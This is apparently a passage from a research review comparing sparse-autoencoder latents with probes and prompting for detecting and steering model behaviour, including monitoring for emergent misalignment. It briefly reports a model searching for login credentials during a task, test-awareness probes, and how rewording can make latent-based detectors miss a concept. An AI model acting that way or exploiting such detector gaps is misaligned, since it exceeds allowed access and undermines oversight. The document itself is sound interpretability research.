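A linear probe is the obvious alternative when examples of the behaviour exist. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) summarises two large comparisons from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B for 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than those that used the model's activations directly, even when data were scarce or labels contained errors. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B, and four simpler methods, including a linear probe and prompting a language model, beat the SAE.

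Partly because of these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues reply that both studies tested concepts specified in advance, whereas SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for. They also cite later work in which SAEs compete better with other methods on known concepts, especially when cost matters.

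Making latents more atomic probably wouldn't change the result for classifiers that can use every latent. The latents are calculated from the activation vector, so they can't contain information that the vector lacks. Atomicity could make it easier to extract the vector's information with few latents or few examples. It could also help an auditor who has no examples and depends on explanations of the latents.

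Probes have problems too. Anthropic built one to detect whether Mythos Preview represented its situation as a test, but the probe was somewhat noisy and agreed only weakly with another method that describes activations in words. Anthropic had more confidence in the cases that both methods flagged, which is a good reason to use latents alongside probes.

SAE size also matters in these comparisons. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) includes an SAE baseline with only 256 latents for activations with 3,584 to 4,096 dimensions. A dictionary this small probably mixes many features through hedging, so its performance would be weak evidence of what a large or atomic dictionary can detect.

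### What a less complete dictionary may miss

A detector that uses only latents can't detect anything the SAE fails to represent. Atomicity can make this limitation worse. An atomic code often needs more active latents, as in the blue-square example, so other concepts may go unrepresented if L0 is fixed.

The average reconstruction error is a poor measure of this risk. Levinson's penalty probably added about 1% of the activations' squared length to the error, if the vectors have length one. Completely losing a concept that occurs on one token in 10,000 and accounts for 5% of the squared length there would add only 0.0005%. The extra 1% could therefore come from losing about 2,000 such concepts, or entirely from slightly less accurate strengths for common concepts, which would hardly affect detection.

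SAEs tend to learn common concepts first, so they are most likely to miss rare ones, and signs of misalignment may well be rare in the text used to train the SAE. If you have examples of a behaviour, you can check whether the SAE missed it by training a probe on the reconstruction error, x − x̂. If the probe detects the behaviour but no latent does, the dictionary has missed it. This check isn't possible for unknown behaviours, where SAEs have the clearest advantage over probes.

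Reconstruction loss matters less for steering than for detection. Wang and colleagues steered by adding decoder directions to the original activation vector, so the vector still contained everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. A dictionary that is atomic but incomplete could therefore be poor for detecting misalignment and still provide good steering directions.

### Why steering has side effects

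If a latent's decoder direction is (a + b)/√2, adding it with strength s adds s/√2 of each part. Adding one unit of a therefore requires s = √2, which also adds a full unit of b. This happens whether the latent is composed or blended, because steering bypasses the encoder, which determines when the latent fires. For example, using Levinson's blended "cookies" latent to make a model write about baking would also push it towards web tracking.

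Absorption affects steering differently from detection. Adding the direction of the "starts with E" latent still works as intended, because that direction is still correct. Setting the latent to zero has no effect on "elephant", because the latent was already inactive there. Adding the "elephant" latent also adds "starts with E". A latent can therefore be good for steering and bad for detection, or the reverse.

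Anthropic found a more puzzling side effect when it steered Mythos Preview with a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" during a task in which the model had searched for login credentials. Subtracting the latent's direction made the model use ordinary means instead. Adding a moderate amount of it also reduced the searching, because the model refused more often. In some other tasks, a moderate amount increased the misbehaviour, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

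Anthropic explains that the latent represents both the action and a negative judgement of it. That sounds like a composed latent, but the evidence from its direction is weak. The most similar emotion directions, including "disgusted", have a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with it, so each accounts for less than 2% of its squared length. The latent could also have a single meaning that later layers respond to in two ways. Removing the emotional part from the direction and steering again would help decide between these explanations, much as removing the S direction did in the spelling experiment.

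### Editing Tokyo with parts of Paris

The 2024 work that introduced meta-SAEs included an early, informal attempt to avoid side effects. It tested whether some of GPT-2 small's associations with Tokyo (country, continent, language and currency) could be changed without changing others. GPT-2 small writes poorly, so the test compared the model's scores for one-word answers.

When they set the Tokyo latent to zero and activated the Paris latent, all four attributes changed to those of Paris. They then rebuilt the Tokyo latent's direction from its meta-latents, leaving out some and adding some from Paris. One combination changed the language to French and the currency to the euro but left Tokyo in Japan and Asia, though in some cases only by a small margin.

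Other combinations of attributes could not be edited separately. One successful edit had no good explanation. It placed Tokyo in France using a meta-latent for words ending in "-us", although neither city's name has that ending.

The researchers found the successful edits by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents. There are many more combinations than the 14 ways to change some but not all of four attributes, so a few edits could have worked by chance. The researchers also didn't check whether the edits affected anything else the model does. The experiment shows that parts of a latent can sometimes have separate effects, but showing that the parts mean what their labels suggest would require choosing edits on some cities and testing them on others.

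### Training nearly orthogonal dictionaries

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference*, tested whether making decoder directions more orthogonal leads to cleaner interventions. Adding latent i's direction with strength δ changes the activation's projection onto latent j's direction by δ cos(wᵢ, wⱼ). They proved an upper limit on the resulting error in the model's output, under simplifying assumptions. The part of this limit that comes from the intervention itself grows with

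δ² Σ_{j≠i} cos²(wᵢ, wⱼ).

No training method can reduce the average of this sum below m/d − 1 for m latents in d dimensions, a limit known as the Welch bound. For the 65,536 latents and 2,304 dimensions in the main experiment, the bound is 27.4, and random directions would give 28.4. A penalty can therefore make the total only slightly smaller than random directions would. It can still remove large cosines between particular latents, which probably matter more, since an SAE's threshold blocks many tiny disturbances but not a large one.

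Miller and colleagues fine-tuned an existing SAE for Gemma 2 2B on maths problems, with a penalty λ on the squared cosines between decoder directions. They then placed the SAE inside the model, so all information at that layer had to pass through it. They froze the decoder and trained parts of the model and the SAE's encoder to work with it.

They found 12 latents for male first names and swapped them for one another in 30 maths problems, which gave 3,960 cases. The model used the new name in 74.9% of cases with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. This share rose steadily as the penalty got stronger, and the model solved the problems about equally well at every penalty strength.

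Two other measures gave less clear results. One is the share of the original answer that reappears in the same order after the swap, where higher is better. The other is the divergence between the latents used in the two answers, where lower is better.

| Penalty λ | Text preserved | Divergence in latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

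The strongest penalty did slightly better than no penalty, but both weaker penalties did worse. Each strength had only one SAE, so differences between training runs could explain both the small improvement and the worse results. The confidence intervals may also be too narrow, because the 3,960 cases reuse the same 30 problems and 12 names.

Swapping one name for another is also an easy test to pass. If both latents contain a shared "male first name" part, removing one latent takes that part out and adding the other puts it back, just as replacing Tokyo with Paris left the model with a complete city. Miller and colleagues also acknowledge that the names don't affect the answers to the problems. A harder test would change one attribute of a person and check that the others stay the same.

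A latent's effect can differ from its explanation. In one unusual case, replacing the latent for "Mike" with one whose explanation mentions aquarium capacity and fish populations made the model call the character Aquaman, though it still solved the problem correctly.

This is the most direct evidence so far that making latents more orthogonal improves interventions. But Miller and colleagues changed the language model along with the dictionary, so the result may not apply to an SAE trained on a fixed model. In an audit, changing the model could also alter the behaviour being investigated.

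### Whether the effects of several latents add up

Correcting a behaviour may require steering with several latents at once. Even if each is atomic, their combined effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects, because the layers after the SAE are not linear. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measured how often the two are equal.

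For each prompt, they removed various subsets of the 16 most active latents and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They then fitted a formula that gives each latent one fixed effect, and used it to predict the results for new subsets. A second formula added an effect for each of the 120 pairs of latents. They also tested combinations of 16 published steering directions on Llama 3.1 8B, measuring the effect on exam questions. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual results.

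| Intervention | Separate effects only | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing active latents (average of 18 settings) | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| Adding steering directions | 0.587 | 0.779 |

The effects of removing latents mostly add up, but the effects of steering with them add up much less. Separate effects explained only about 36% of the variance between steering combinations, and including pairwise effects raised this to 61%. One likely reason is that steering pushes activations further from their usual values. In line with this, halving the size of the removals made their effects more additive in eight of nine settings. Testing steering directions one at a time is therefore a poor way to choose a combination.

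Ma and colleagues tested the effect of blending latents in a control, though they didn't compare more and less atomic SAEs. They replaced the 16 latents' contributions with mixtures of those contributions that had the same total. The mixtures' effects were less additive than the original latents' effects in all 18 settings. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the share of variance not explained by the separate effects rose from 2% to 12%. This suggests that blending makes combined effects harder to predict, but these mixtures blend latents much more thoroughly than ordinary training is likely to.

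Across six SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 3 1B, reconstruction error had almost no correlation with mistakes in predicting whether a combination would raise or lower the behaviour score. A small loss in reconstruction may therefore have little effect on how predictable steering is.

#### Latents that disappear in combination

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether latents stay active when concepts combine. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" and others for "yellow". They built 200 series of phrases, each adding up to five adjectives to a noun, and checked which latents were active on the noun in each phrase.

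Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents active on the noun alone, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. Some losses may be harmless, since a latent that responds to a noun directly after "a" should turn off when an adjective comes between them. A control that changes the preceding word without changing the meaning would show how many losses are of this kind.

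Absorption could also explain some losses, if a latent for a specific kind of shovel replaces the general shovel latent. But Matryoshka SAEs, which have much less absorption, showed similar trends. Bolik and colleagues also found that, in the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may have used that information before the layer under study.

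Rewording a message could therefore stop a latent from firing even though the relevant concept is still present, and a detector that relies on that latent would miss it. Checking several tokens and layers should make such misses less likely. The results for Matryoshka SAEs suggest that reducing absorption would not be enough to prevent them.

### Simpler ways to steer

Atomic latents also have to be compared with methods that don't need an SAE. Wu and colleagues, whose detection results appear above, asked models to answer a question while bringing in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model rated whether each answer was fluent, addressed the question and included the concept. Prompting and fine-tuning both did better than steering with SAE latents.

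Part of the gap may come from how the latents were chosen. Each was the latent that best predicted whether a text contained the concept, but the aquarium latent shows that what activates a latent can be a poor guide to what it makes the model write. Selecting latents by their effects or removing unwanted parts from their directions might narrow the gap, but steering would still be more complicated than writing a prompt.

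Fine-tuning also worked well against emergent misalignment, where latents were more useful for finding the problem than for fixing it. Wang and colleagues reduced misaligned answers from a model trained on insecure code to 0.1% by fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%. Subtracting the toxic persona latent's direction also reduced misalignment, but the researchers had to limit how much they subtracted to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%.
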